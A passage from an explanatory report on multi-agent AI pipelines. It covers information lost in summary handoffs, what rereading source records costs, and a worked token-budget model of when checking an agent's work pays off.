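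The evidence comes from one session of 89 tasks, in which accuracy was no worse than when each task had its own session. Because the tasks could also be done separately, this result gives little evidence of whether the procedure keeps information that a much later task needs.

When a summary is necessary, writing it from the source record avoids the additional loss from summarising earlier summaries. However, the amount of reading grows quickly if each writer rereads everything. In Liu's eight-agent chains, the first writer read one record, the second read two, and so on, for a total of 36, compared with eight in an ordinary chain. Liu reports that the extra experiments, including these, cost several times more to run.

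Longer notes are a cheaper alternative and did about as well in those games for all three models tested. If rereading a contract file for every update is too expensive, a company could allow a longer summary and rewrite it from the file less often.

### Paying for a check or removing a handoff

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models mathematically when checking is worth the tokens it uses. Each agent after the first has a fixed token budget that covers the summary, its own work, the check and one retry. Checking helps if the agent fails less often with the check and retry than it would if it used those tokens for its own work.

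Suppose a drafting agent fails on 10% of letters when it uses all its tokens for drafting, and on 14% when some of them go to a check. If the check catches 60% of the failures and a retry repairs 70% of those, the final failure rate is 14% × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7), or about 8%, so the check is worthwhile. If the check catches only 30%, the rate is about 11%, and the company would do better to use all the tokens for drafting. False alarms would make either result worse.

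The model has a separate term for the information lost in summarising, on the assumption that checking the agent's work doesn't reduce this loss. In another invented example, each checked agent succeeds 95% of the time and each summary preserves what is needed 97% of the time. Ignoring the first agent's failures, a chain with one handoff has a success rate of 0.95 × 0.97, or about 92%. With three handoffs, the rate falls to 78%. Even if the checks prevented every failure by the agents, it would rise only to 91%, because the summaries would still lose information.

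A check that restores missing clauses to the summary would reduce that loss, so the assumption doesn't hold for every handoff check. But removing a handoff avoids both the loss and the need to check for it. The handoff to the reviewer would be the easiest to remove from Singh and Pawar's chain, because the reviewer did little to expose errors.
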